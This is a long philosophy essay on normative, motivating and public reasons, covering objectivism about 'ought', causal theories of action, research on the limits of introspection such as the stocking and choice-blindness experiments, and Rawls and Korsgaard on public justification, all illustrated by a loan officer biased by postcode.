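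If Carla's subjective reason is that the pill has a 0.5 chance of curing her, her belief is true, so condition (b) makes it an objective reason to take a pill that will kill her. If her reason is that the pill *will* cure her, the definition fails because she doesn't believe this. Eric Vogelstein would accept any degree of confidence in place of belief, but then we would have subjective reasons to do almost anything, since we can seldom be completely sure that an act won't bring about something wonderful. His proposal also misdescribes Carla's reason, which is that the pill *might* cure her. The doctor's reason not to prescribe B raises the same difficulty. If B happens to be the cure, an informed adviser would not count the chance that it will kill the patient as a reason against prescribing it.

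Schroeder answered in 2018 that whether a probability belief is true can depend on one's perspective. It is true from Carla's perspective, though not from that of someone who knows what the pill does, that the pill is 0.5 likely to cure her, and this is an objective reason for her to take it. But this answer makes objective reasons depend on a perspective too, which the word "objective" was supposed to rule out. Logins avoids the problem more simply by defining subjective reasons by the evidence, because a chance of 0.5 can then be a reason on Carla's evidence without being an objective one. However, this definition does not settle how the two kinds of reason are related.

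### Three views about "ought"

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips the light switch. By a coincidence nobody could have foreseen, this causes a small lightning flash next door that badly burns the neighbour. Should the person have left the switch alone?

*Objectivists*, including Thomson and Peter Graham, think that what someone ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not she could have known them. On their view, Jackson's doctor ought to prescribe the drug that is in fact the cure, and the rescuers ought to block the shaft the men are in.

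One argument for objectivism comes from advice. Suppose an electrician discovers the fault and telephones the person just before she flips the switch to say, "You ought not to touch that." He seems to be right, although he hasn't asked what she knows. If she had already concluded that she could turn on the light, he also seems to be correcting her, which suggests that they were both answering the same question and that the facts determine the answer.

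*Perspectivists* think that a fact affects what someone ought to do only if that person knows it or otherwise has access to it. They can reply that the electrician's call changes what she knows. By the time she acts, her own evidence counts against flipping the switch, so his advice is true on their view too. This reply doesn't work if he can't contact her. Suppose he sees her hand on the switch through a window and tells a colleague, "She ought not to touch that." A perspectivist has to say that he is wrong, or that he only means it would be better if she didn't.

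Advice doesn't always support objectivism. Suppose the rescuers at the mine ask an experienced colleague who also has no idea where the men are. She tells them to block neither shaft, which is excellent advice. But according to objectivism, they certainly ought not to follow it. The electrician can base his advice on facts that the person lacks because he has those facts, while an adviser without them goes by the odds, just as the person deciding would.

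The miners case also raises a problem for objectivism from the rescuers' point of view. They know that blocking neither shaft is not what they objectively ought to do, yet any decent rescuer would block neither. Objectivists can answer that some wrongs are worse than others. If the rescuers block neither shaft, one miner will certainly die, whereas if they block one, five will die on average, and a conscientious person will accept a small wrong to avoid the risk of a terrible one. This answer leads to the right action, but it adds a second standard for choosing sensibly when one doesn't know what one ought to do.

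Perspectivists disagree about what an agent's knowledge restricts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Kiesewetter applies the restriction to normative reasons themselves, while Errol Lord applies it only to the reasons that determine what someone ought to do. On Kiesewetter's version, the applicant's true income was no reason for the loan officer to lend, because she didn't know it. On Lord's version, it could be a reason, but it didn't affect what she ought to have done. Lord's version makes it easier to describe what went wrong at the bank, since the man had a good case for a loan all along.

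Schroeder and Parfit think "ought" has more than one sense. Objective reasons determine what someone *objectively* ought to do, and subjective reasons determine what she *subjectively* ought to do. Thomson's householder objectively ought to leave the switch alone, but subjectively she may flip it. Wodak uses a patient called Anna to show how each sense is used. A blue pill would cure her, but she believes only the red one would. Someone who knew the facts should advise her to take the blue pill, but should not criticise her for taking the red one.

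One might object that the rescuers are asking a single question, and telling them that they objectively ought to block one of the shafts but subjectively ought to block neither doesn't help them. A defender of the distinction can answer that the rescuers can't follow the objective "ought" without knowing where the men are, so the subjective one has to guide them. The objective "ought" still explains what they are hoping to find out, since locating the men in time would let them save all ten instead of nine. But perspectivists can give the same explanation, because the rescuers can calculate that benefit from their own evidence.

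All three views therefore end up with two standards. Objectivists need one for choosing sensibly under ignorance, and perspectivists need one for what would in fact have been best. They still disagree about which standard people use when they ask themselves what they ought to do. The miners case seems to favour the perspectivists here, because once the rescuers work out that blocking neither shaft saves nine lives, that settles what they should do, even though they still don't know which option is best. But the case doesn't show that the electrician was wrong when he spoke to his colleague, and the view that there are several "oughts" explains his remark most easily.

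### Rationality and blame

Parfit used "rational" as a term of praise, close to "sensible" or "smart". In that sense, whether an act is rational depends on how things look to the person acting. Whiting proposes that an act is rational in one respect whenever the person has a subjective reason to do it, and rational overall when her subjective reasons favour it overall. So refusing on the basis of the uncorrected file was rational in one respect, whatever the applicant really earned.

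Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue in *Which Reasons?* that there are two kinds of rationality. Way (2022) explains the difference in *Fitting Things Together*, a review of Worsnip's book on the subject. A person is *substantively* rational when she responds correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what her evidence supports. She is *structurally* rational when her attitudes fit together, for instance when her beliefs are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* suggests that when we say it isn't rational to believe in astrology, we seem to mean that the evidence is strongly against it, not that everyone who believes in it is incoherent.

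The officer who ignores the correction may be coherent. She believes that the man earns 18,000, thinks this is a good reason to refuse, and refuses. Her mistake is substantive, because her evidence showed that he earned 48,000. A different officer would be incoherent if she read the note, concluded that she ought to approve the loan, and still intended to refuse it. She could become coherent either by approving the loan or by talking herself out of her conclusion, but only approving the loan would respond to her evidence. This helps explain why Fogal and Worsnip deny that structural rationality is a matter of responding to reasons of any kind.

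Fogal and Worsnip think that the most promising account of substantive rationality appeals to evidence-relative reasons, but that it is hard to say precisely what these are. Ben's game show illustrates the difficulty. He is irrational to keep door 1 if rationality requires him to respond to every reason his evidence provides, but not if it requires him to respond only to reasons he can use. Fogal and Worsnip's own challenge leads them to question whether reasons are the basic notion even in substantive rationality. If they are not, that is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain rationality in terms of reasons.

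Blame also depends on how things looked to the person. Thomson's householder did nothing to deserve blame, although her neighbour was badly hurt. Now suppose a man flips a switch because he believes it will burn his neighbour, but the wire is broken and nothing happens. He deserves blame, even though no danger counted against flipping the switch. Sylvan, in *Respect and the reality of apparent reasons*, explains such cases by arguing that we have a further duty of respect. We violate it whenever we do what appears to violate one of our ordinary duties, even if the appearance is false.

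An honest mistake in the file excuses the officer for being wrong about the income, but a mistake she made by ignoring a visible correction does not, or not fully. Neither mistake excuses her for using the postcode, because she can have a good reason to refuse without refusing for that reason.

### Why both count as reasons

Many philosophers want to explain everything about what people ought to do in terms of reasons. If there are both objective and subjective "oughts", this project needs both objective and subjective reasons, and the two kinds of reasons should have something important in common. Wodak (2019), in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Reasons*, argues that under the usual definitions they don't.

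A theory of reasons needs to explain the relation between a reason and what it favours. One suggestion is that both kinds of reason are propositions, which can be true or false, but this doesn't show that both kinds relate to what they favour in the same way. Two different relations can hold between the same sorts of things. For example, one event can happen after another or cause another, but nobody needs a single theory of both relations just because both hold between events.

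The usual definitions of subjective reasons mention objective reasons, but Wodak thinks this connects the two kinds only superficially. He compares them to jade, which can be either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with quite different chemical compositions. If we defined nephrite as the mineral that people believe to be jadeite, we would link the two words without showing that the minerals are alike. Likewise, if a subjective reason is only something a person *believes* to favour an act, it need not favour the act at all. Wodak also compares subjective reasons, on the usual accounts, to attempted homicide. We need the idea of homicide to explain attempted homicide, but unlike homicide and suicide, it isn't a way of killing.

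A satisfactory account should also cover reasons for attitudes. In another of Wodak's examples, Fitz admires the mathematician Kurt Gödel for theorems that, in the story, Gödel stole from a man named Schmidt. Fitz has a subjective reason to admire Gödel but plausibly no objective one. The standard definition has particular trouble with reasons for belief. If a claim's truth is an objective reason to believe it, the definition implies that merely believing the claim gives a person a subjective reason to believe it. The officer who ignores the correction could then cite her own belief about the applicant's income in support of that same belief.

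Wodak's alternative explains the difference between objective and subjective reasons for action by the difference between objective and subjective reasons for belief. On one version, a reason to act consists of a reason to want some end and a reason to believe that the act is a means to it. The officer has reason to want the bank to avoid bad debts, and reason to believe that refusing this man is a way to do so.

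Wodak explains subjective reasons for belief by distinguishing a belief from the method that produced it. Objective reasons favour believing what is true, so they also favour methods that reliably lead to true beliefs. When the best method produces a false belief, the facts favour that belief only indirectly, by favouring the method. On this account, subjective reasons still involve real favouring. Reading the file is normally a reliable way to learn an applicant's income, so the officer had a subjective reason to believe the mistyped figure.

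This account also gives a clear answer about the correction, because a good method of reading files includes reading the notes next to the figures. Once the correction is there, nothing favours the belief that the man earns 18,000, even indirectly. The account extends to uncertainty if we replace the best method with the most accurate overall set of degrees of confidence. Carla's confidence of 0.5 can belong to that set even though the pill will not cure her. Together with her reason to want to live, that confidence gives her a subjective reason to take the pill.

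Wodak presents this as a sketch, and its appeal to reliability raises a problem. Sylvan thinks people should respond to how things look even in a world like that of *The Matrix*, where a machine gives everyone false experiences. Trusting one's senses is unreliable there, so it is hard to see how the facts of that world could favour it. Wodak could measure reliability by how methods perform in our world, or assess them in some other way. But if people in the machine still have subjective reasons, the facts of their own world don't seem to explain why.

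Another option is to deny that the two kinds need to be unified. Kiesewetter has pointed out that if we speak of "reasons and apparent reasons" instead of "objective and subjective reasons", it is natural to conclude that only the first kind has any real authority. On that view, the officer's false belief gave her only the appearance of a reason to refuse. It is then hard to say why anyone should care about being rational when appearances are misleading. Sylvan tries to answer this by extending the duty of respect from moral duties to reasons in general. If the officer had believed that the man's low income settled the matter against him, but had lent him the money on a whim, she would have violated a real duty to respect reasons, even though he was a good customer all along.

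## What moved the agent: motivating reasons, causes and self-report

The loan officer had a subjective reason to refuse the applicant, but his postcode determined the outcome. To find out what moved her, we need to know what it is to act for a reason, and whether she could tell us her reason if she tried to answer honestly.

### What moved Othello

In Shakespeare's play, Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she has been unfaithful, which she hasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to separate three questions. The first is whether any fact about Desdemona favours killing her, and none does. The second is what consideration Othello acts on, which is the false claim that she has been unfaithful. The third is what explains the killing, which is the fact that Othello *believes* she has been unfaithful.

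Philosophers have often used "motivating reason" and "explanatory reason" interchangeably. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues that they shouldn't, because a motivating reason is something the agent could use as a premise in deciding what to do, and many good explanations of actions don't cite such a premise. For example, Fred gives a lot to charity because he is generous, but he doesn't reason "I am generous, so I'll give". Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, but forgetting can't have been her reason for staying away.

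Moods and aims are also explanatory reasons rather than motivating ones. Othello's jealousy helps to explain what he did, but the consideration he acted on was Desdemona's supposed infidelity. That was also his reason for being jealous and for wanting to kill her. The encyclopedia describes this use of "motivating reason" as partly a stipulation, since jealousy does motivate people in the everyday sense.

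An act has many explanatory reasons, and which one we mention depends on what we think the listener already knows. Alvarez's tulips died because the spring was unusually cold, and also because she didn't bring them indoors. Similarly, the bank refused the applicant because of his postcode, because the officer was on duty that day, and because nobody checked her decision. Someone who asks the officer "Why did you refuse him?" usually wants to know the consideration she acted on, but any of these reasons could be a true answer.

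### Two reasons, one of them idle

Davidson's account of acting for a reason starts with what he called a *primary reason*, which pairs a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind with a belief that the act in question is of that kind. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, explains this with a man who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. The man turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally, and the difference seems to lie in what he wants and believes.

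Someone can have a primary reason for an act, and perform the act, without acting on that reason. In an example from the encyclopedia, a person hoovers the house early in the morning. There won't be time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, which the person would welcome. The person might be acting on both considerations or only one. Even if only the lack of time counted, the person still wanted and foresaw the annoyance, and it would have made the hoovering just as intelligible. Something must make it true that the person hoovered *because* time was short. Davidson's answer was that the pair of attitudes about time caused the hoovering and the pair about the neighbour did not. He thought the central question was whether the agent "performed the action because he had the reason", and that nobody had explained this "because" without appealing to causes.

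Davidson's opponents had said that giving a reason explains an act by redescribing it or by placing it in a wider pattern. But the hoovering fits the pattern of saving time and the pattern of annoying the neighbour equally well. They had also argued that a reason cannot cause an act, because a cause and its effect must be distinct events and stating someone's reason just describes the act again. Davidson replied that we can describe a pain as the one caused by the dentist's drilling, and the drilling and the pain are still two events.

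Philosophers disagree about whether Davidson's challenge still stands. Capraru writes in *Why are people often rational?* that Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have all met it without treating reasons as causes. Capraru still defends the causal view, arguing that people very often do what they have reason to do, and that this would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons didn't cause their actions. This is a good argument about people in general, but it helps less with the person hoovering, who had two reasons for the same act and would have been rational to act on either.

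A practical way to find out which reason moved someone is to ask what they would have done without it. For example, would they still have hoovered if the neighbour had been away? The answer is good evidence but not conclusive, because another reason might have led to the same action. Someone who hoovered only because time was short might, with a free day ahead, have thought of the neighbour and hoovered for that reason instead. Lack of time would then be the real reason, even though they would have hoovered without it.

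Causation is not enough either, as Davidson himself showed with a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief together gave him a reason to let go, and they caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Brewer says that although the climber's attitudes gave a reason for letting go, their support for the act played no part in bringing it about. Any equally frightening thought would have had the same effect.

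The same could happen at the bank. Suppose the officer reads the figure of 18,000, thinks it counts against the loan, and is so upset at the prospect of disappointing another family that her hand slips and she clicks "refuse". Her belief about his income supported refusal and caused it, but she didn't refuse for that reason.

Davidson's causal theory therefore needs the attitudes to cause the act *in the right way*, and Davidson thought it hopeless to spell out what that way is. Keil defends him on this point in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. Others have tried to spell it out. Speaks describes one proposal, which requires the agent's attitudes to keep guiding a bodily movement while it happens, and the more distant results to come about according to the agent's plan. This deals with the climber, whose fingers were slipping out of his control. But Speaks also raises the worry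 that, if Davidson is right that no definition is possible, Davidson may not have explained the word "because" any better than his opponents did.

### Are motivating reasons states of mind?

Davidson's primary reasons are mental states, and until about 2000 most philosophers of action agreed that motivating reasons are mental states. This view, called *psychologism*, is attractive because a consideration can't move anyone who is unaware of it. Even if Desdemona had been as unfaithful as Iago claimed, Othello would not have killed her if he hadn't believed it.

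Jonathan Dancy's objection relies on what he calls the normative constraint, and it goes like this:

1. It must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could favour an act.
2. What favours an act is something that is or could be the case, such as a child's being in danger.
3. A mental state is not something that is or could be the case.
4. So motivating reasons are not mental states.

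Defenders of psychologism can say instead that reasons are *facts about* mental states, not the mental states themselves. On this view, when Jo runs for the bus, her reason is the fact that she believes she is late. This satisfies the constraint, because such facts can favour acts. But people seldom act on them. The encyclopedia mentions a man who decides to see a doctor because he is convinced that the security services are after him. His reason is a fact about his own mind. If he had gone into hiding instead, his reason would have been that the security services were after him, and he would not have reasoned about his beliefs. Most actions are like going into hiding in this respect. Othello, for example, thinks about what Desdemona has done, not about what he believes.

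Susanne Mantel has suggested that a mental state can satisfy the constraint if its *content* matches a fact that favours the act, without the two being the same thing. According to the encyclopedia, this is unclear. If the content motivates the agent, the reason is not a mental state, because what somebody believes is not a state of that person. But if the state does, it is hard to see how the suggestion answers Dancy.

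*Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'* (Alvarez, 2008) traces some of the appeal of psychologism to an ambiguity in "my belief", which can mean my believing something or the thing I believe. Suppose Alvarez gives her cousin money because he says he needs it for the rent, and then discovers that he wanted a television. What she acted on was false. But it was true that she believed him, so her believing can't be what she acted on. She had to believe that he needed the money in order to act on it, but that doesn't make her believing the thing she acted on. Similarly, she has to have money in order to pay for something, but she pays with the money and not with her having it.

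False beliefs are also a problem for Dancy's side. If motivating reasons are facts, Othello had none, because there was no infidelity. If they are things people believe, true or false, we should be able to say that Alvarez's reason for giving her cousin money was that he needed it, although he didn't. That sounds close to a contradiction. In the encyclopedia, Peter Unger makes the same point about a man whose reason was that the store was going to close, when it wasn't. People normally avoid the awkwardness by saying "because she believed that he needed it", which brings back the mental state that Dancy wanted to exclude.

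Alvarez's solution is that a false belief can motivate without being a reason. It is only an apparent reason, which is no more a reason than a fake Vermeer is a Vermeer. Dancy and several others accept false considerations as motivating reasons, along with the odd sentences that result. The encyclopedia questions whether the dispute is about much more than a word, but suggests that it is if we want one notion of a reason to cover every use. A false claim can serve as a premise in reasoning, but it can't determine what anyone ought to do or explain why anything happened. Glock describes the wider dispute as one between "subjectivist" approaches, which treat reasons as mental states, and "objectivist" approaches, which treat them as what is believed. This differs from the contrast between subjective and objective reasons.

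The wording of a person's stated reason can determine whether it is true. Suppose an honest colleague of the officer's reads the mistyped file and really does refuse the man because of his income. If she tells him "I refused because you earn 18,000", her statement is false, because he doesn't earn that amount. "I refused because I believed that you earn 18,000" is true, because it correctly reports what moved her, even though her belief about his income was mistaken.

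### The rescuer who wants a reward

Dancy describes the best case as one in which there is a good reason for an act and the agent's motivating reason coincides with it. Julia Markovits gives an example in which they coincide but something is still missing. A passer-by runs into a burning house because he can help a trapped child escape. This is a normative reason to go in, and it is also his motivating reason. But he cares that he can save the child only because he expects praise and a reward. If he had thought that nobody would find out, he would have walked on.

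If someone asks the reward-seeker why he went in, he can truthfully answer that there was a child inside. That fact is a moral reason to go in, but he doesn't respond to it as one, because the value of the child's life plays no part in his motivation. Kant said that acts like this lack *moral worth*, meaning that the agent did the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. Markovits and Nomy Arpaly argue that an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. This view is attractive, but it needs to explain what acting for those reasons involves in a way that excludes the reward-seeker.

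One option is to require the right kind of desire, so that the rescuer must have wanted to save the child for the child's own sake. Markovits and Arpaly both develop versions of this view. Errol Lord and others instead require a kind of knowledge, such as knowing that the fact is a reason, or knowing how to treat it as one. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a favourite example of Arpaly's, counts against the more demanding knowledge requirements. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that he is doing wrong. If he is responding to Jim as a person, he seems to deserve credit, even though he doesn't know that he has good reason to help.

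Someone who is right only by luck may also not be acting on the fact that seems to be their reason. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that reads five, and leaves for an appointment. It happens to be five. John Hyman and other philosophers hold that this fact did not guide her, because she didn't know it. Dustin Locke disagrees. In his example, a man drives through a district full of fake barn fronts and heads for the one real barn. Most philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, but Locke thinks the fact that it is a barn can still guide him.

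### The stocking experiment

Davidson noticed that people usually say why they did something without looking for evidence. He allowed that they could be wrong, but thought it usually makes little sense to ask how they know. This is puzzling if their reasons are causes. Seeing a fire or having a headache isn't enough to know what caused it, and Speaks finds that Davidson never explains how we can know the causes of our actions without evidence.

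In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people mostly cannot know what caused their own judgments and behaviour. In their best-known experiment, they posed as market researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected them, virtually everyone denied it.

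People don't always prefer the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists experiments in which people favoured the middle item, including studies with highlighter pens, chairs and chewing gum. But Nisbett and Wilson's argument requires only that position affected the choices in their own study and that the participants didn't know it.

Another of their experiments better shows how many people were wrong. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Learning the pair made "Tide" a more likely answer. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose on average from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, their mothers used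 it, or they liked the box.

On those averages, if 100 students learn the pairs, about 20 will give the expected word, and about 10 of those 20 would have given it anyway. Those 10 could truthfully say that the cue made no difference, but we can't tell from the experiment which students they are. When the experimenters asked directly about the cues, a third of the students said that the words had probably affected them, but these reports didn't match the cues' likely effects well. For one target word, nobody reported an effect. For another, more than twice as many students reported an effect as the cue had probably influenced.

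People also get the direction of influence wrong. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked the teacher and mostly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that they disliked him partly because of his accent, when in fact his coldness had made them dislike the accent.

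People also report influences that don't exist. Students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving they found it. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had made the passage more moving. Other students, who had not read the description beforehand, predicted almost exactly the same thing.

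That match is the best evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of what people are doing. On their account, a person who says why she did something is often applying a theory, shared by most people around her, about what usually causes such a response, rather than observing her own thinking. For example, she thinks messy cribs are upsetting, so she concludes that the crib upset her. An outsider can apply the same theory, so the outsider's guess agrees with her report, and both are right when the theory happens to fit. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expected people to be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and seems a plausible cause, and inaccurate otherwise, as with the stockings, whose position does not seem a plausible cause of thinking them well made.

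The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had picked situations in which they thought people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out to be no better than the subjects' reports. People in the stocking study might have suspected the truth and denied it to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also asked their questions seconds or minutes afterwards, so the studies don't show that somebody who paid close attention at the time would have done as badly.

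### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to check people's explanations against their actual choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

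People noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps when they happened. The figure was still only about a quarter when the researchers included people who said later that they had suspected something. The rest of the time, people explained why they preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones they gave for choices they had really made. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

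If a person says she chose a face for its earrings, but the face she chose had none, she can't be reporting what moved her. She must have produced the explanation afterwards, from what was in front of her. But it doesn't follow that explanations of real choices come about in the same way. Even if an invented explanation sounds as fluent as a genuine one, that isn't a reason to reject genuine explanations.

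### Did the experimenters ask about causes or reasons?

The philosopher Constantine Sandis argues that studies like these conflate what caused a decision with the agent's reasons for it. Suppose a shopper picks the right-most stockings because they seem softer to her, and they seem softer because she felt them last. If she says "They were softer", she accurately reports her motivating reason, the consideration she acted on, even though the pairs were identical and her belief, like Othello's, was false. Having felt them last is an explanatory reason for her choice, but she didn't act on it and doesn't know it had any effect. Asking her whether position affected her is therefore a question about a cause, as it would be to ask Othello whether Iago's tone of voice affected him.

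*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar case against the usual reading of the stocking experiment. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people may be able to introspect, with the psychological causes of that process, which they can't. It argues that they have also confused introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back on a decision.

This reply works only if the stockings seemed softer to the shopper before she chose them. She may equally have picked the right-hand pair first and noticed how soft they were only when the interviewer asked why. In that case softness played no part in her decision, and her answer is a sincere rationalisation. Nisbett and Wilson recorded what people chose and said, which would be the same in both cases. So the experiment shows that people were unaware of a cause of their choices, but not that they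 were wrong about their reasons. The reply is much weaker against choice blindness, because nobody can have chosen a face for earrings it didn't have.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with the faces, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer guided the participant through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this guidance, people detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases. Much of the original failure was therefore a failure to attend or to remember, rather than a permanent limit. However, to detect a swap it is enough to remember which face one pointed to, and a person could remember that without knowing why she liked it.

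### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

Most decisions are less odd than a choice between identical stockings. People choose flats by rent, size and distance from work, and what we want to know is whether they can say how much each of these counted. Adam Morris, Ryan Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, compared the weights people say they gave to such attributes with weights fitted to their choices. Researchers have since made the same comparison with language models. For a loan officer, it would go as follows:

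1. Prepare a large number of files that differ in income, debts and postcode. Vary the three independently, so that people in the poorer district don't always have the lower incomes.
2. Have the officer approve or refuse each one.
3. Score every attribute +1 if it is favourable and −1 if it is not, and assume that her decision depends on a weighted total, *s* = (*a* × income) + (*b* × debts) + (*c* × postcode). A standard formula turns the total into a chance of approval, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), which is 50 per cent when *s* is zero and approaches 100 per cent as *s* grows.
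4. Have a computer search for the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make her actual decisions most probable. These are the *fitted* weights.
5. Ask her how much each attribute counted. These are the *stated* weights.
6. Put both sets on the same scale, for instance by making each add up to 6, and compare them.

Suppose the fitted weights come out as 1 for income, 1 for debts and 4 for postcode. The officer says that income and debts mattered equally and that postcode did not matter at all, so her stated weights are 3, 3 and 0. The two sets make very different predictions about an applicant with few debts who lives in the wrong district:

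| File | Chance of approval, fitted weights | Chance of approval, stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Income 18,000, his own postcode | 2% | 50% |
| Income 18,000, a postcode across town | 98% | 50% |
| Income 48,000, his own postcode | 12% | Over 99% |

If she were right about herself, correcting his income would almost guarantee him the loan. But according to the weights that describe what she does, correcting it would barely help him, and moving house would get him the loan.

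This method improves on the stocking experiment by giving a separate result for each person and measuring how far off she is. Morris and colleagues found that people's reports were often fairly accurate. That counts against a sweeping reading of Nisbett and Wilson, but it is consistent with their prediction that people would be accurate when the attributes are in plain view and obviously relevant to the choice, as they are in this kind of task. To show that people are observing their own decisions and not applying a shared theory, the researcher also has to ask outsiders to guess the weights. If the outsiders do as well as the person who decided, her report could be accurate without any introspection.

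The fitted weights can mislead if the assumptions behind them are wrong. If an officer never lends to anyone earning below 20,000, whatever else is in the file, she is applying a cut-off, and a weighted total will misdescribe how she decides. If the researcher leaves out an attribute, its influence may be attributed to another that is correlated with it. Had postcodes been left out, and had incomes been lower in the poorer district, income would have looked more important than it was. The weights also summarise many decisions, so they are better evidence about how the officer generally decides than about why she refused this particular man. Finally, a weight of 4 for postcode does not show whether she thought about the postcode or never noticed it.

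### The officer who does not know

Suppose that she never noticed it. She has no opinion about people from that district and would say, if asked, that an address shouldn't count against a borrower. The manager asks why she refused the man, and she sincerely answers that his income was too low. Since she isn't trying to deceive anyone, the question of what justification she may offer doesn't arise yet. She might still be wrong in two different ways.

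In one of them, the postcode works like the position of the stockings in Sandis's kind of reply. Something about the address makes her uneasy, so 18,000 looks worse to her than it would have on another file, and she refuses him in the light of that figure. Low income is then her motivating reason, and she reports it correctly, but she misses the explanatory reason behind it. If the file had shown 48,000, the same uneasiness would have led her to object to something else, perhaps his debts or how recently he changed jobs, and she would have reported that just as sincerely. She will therefore be wrong about what would have happened otherwise when she tells the manager that she would have approved him on a better income.

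In the other case, the address determines her decision before she has weighed anything. She then looks through the file for a justification, finds the low income, and remembers it as her reason. Her report is a rationalisation. Low income was never her motivating reason, although she had it in mind by the time she wrote the letter.

She may not be able to tell these two versions apart, because in both she remembers looking at a low figure and deciding to refuse. A guided interview might help her recall the order of events. It is less likely to reveal the influence of the postcode, since she never thought of it as counting against him in either version. Her manager could discover that influence without asking her anything, by giving her pairs of files that differ only in the address.

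## Public reasons: what is offered to others as justification

Comparing pairs of files would show the manager what influenced the refusal, but not whether low income, the ground cited in the letter, was a good ground. By citing low income, the bank claims both that low income justifies the refusal and that it is why the officer refused, and either claim can be true without the other.

Here, an offered reason is *sound* if the consideration is true and strong enough to justify the act. The loan example assumes that an income of 18,000 is enough to justify refusal if the applicant really earns that. Small changes to the example give all four combinations.

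| | True as a report of motive | False as a report of motive |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound as a justification** | He earns 18,000. The officer refuses him for that reason and cites his income. | He earns 18,000. The officer refuses him because of his postcode and cites his income. |
| **Unsound as a justification** | He earns 48,000, but the file says 18,000. An honest officer believes the file, refuses him for that reason and cites his income. | He earns 48,000, but the file says 18,000. The officer refuses him because of his postcode and cites his income. |

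The bank sends the same letter in all four cases. The original case is at the bottom right, where both claims are false. The case at the top right is probably the hardest for the applicant to challenge. He checks his payslips and finds that the bank has his income right, and he knows that low income counts against a borrower, but he can't see that someone else got a loan on the same income.

A stated reason is false as a report if the person giving it is lying or is sincerely mistaken about their own motives, as in the cases Nisbett and Wilson studied. An officer who wrote "we refused you because of your postcode" would be accurately reporting an unsound reason. That letter would be the easiest to contest, so anyone with a bad motive has an incentive to cite something else.

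### Why the audience matters

A fact can favour an act whether or not anyone mentions it, but a public reason is offered to particular people, and some of them may have reason to accept it when others don't. Suppose the officer tells her manager that refusing the applicant kept her within her lending target for the month. The manager, who set the target, may accept this as a justification. The applicant would understand it but have no reason to accept it.

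Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, makes a similar point about Michael Servetus, who was burned at the stake for heresy in Calvin's Geneva in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but no one could reasonably expect him to accept that reason as a free and equal citizen. Rawls therefore describes public justification as "argument addressed to others", which must be valid and must also start from premises that the speaker accepts and thinks the others could reasonably accept too.

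Some philosophers think that every reason involves an audience in this way, at least potentially. Postema (1995), in *Public Practical Reason*, traces the idea to Kant, who held that anyone who makes a reasoned judgement claims the agreement of all other rational beings and must submit the judgement to them. Korsgaard's argument that reasons must be shareable starts from someone complaining about what another person is doing. In Nagel's example, as Ayars, in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, retells it, I am standing on your broken toe. You don't merely dislike this. You resent it, and your resentment assumes that I have a reason to stop. Korsgaard develops the thought roughly as follows:

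1. You ask me, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?"
2. I realise that I would resent it, and would think that the other person had a reason to stop.
3. I would make this claim simply as a person, so you can make the same claim on me.
4. I must therefore either stop or give up my own claim not to be used in this way. Korsgaard thinks I can't give it up, because nobody can consent to being used as a mere means.

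Korsgaard uses this argument against Nagel's later view that a reason not to harm someone belongs only to the person who would do the harm. If that were so, the reason would be like my reason to climb Kilimanjaro, and you would have no grounds to complain if I ignored it. Since a victim plainly is entitled to complain, the victim and the person doing the harm must share the reason. Korsgaard concludes that "the only reasons that are possible are the reasons we can share". She extends this to personal ambitions. Someone who says only "I just want to" has not given a reason to climb a mountain, but a mountaineer can tell other people about the views and about overcoming fear, and they can see the point of climbing even if they never do it.

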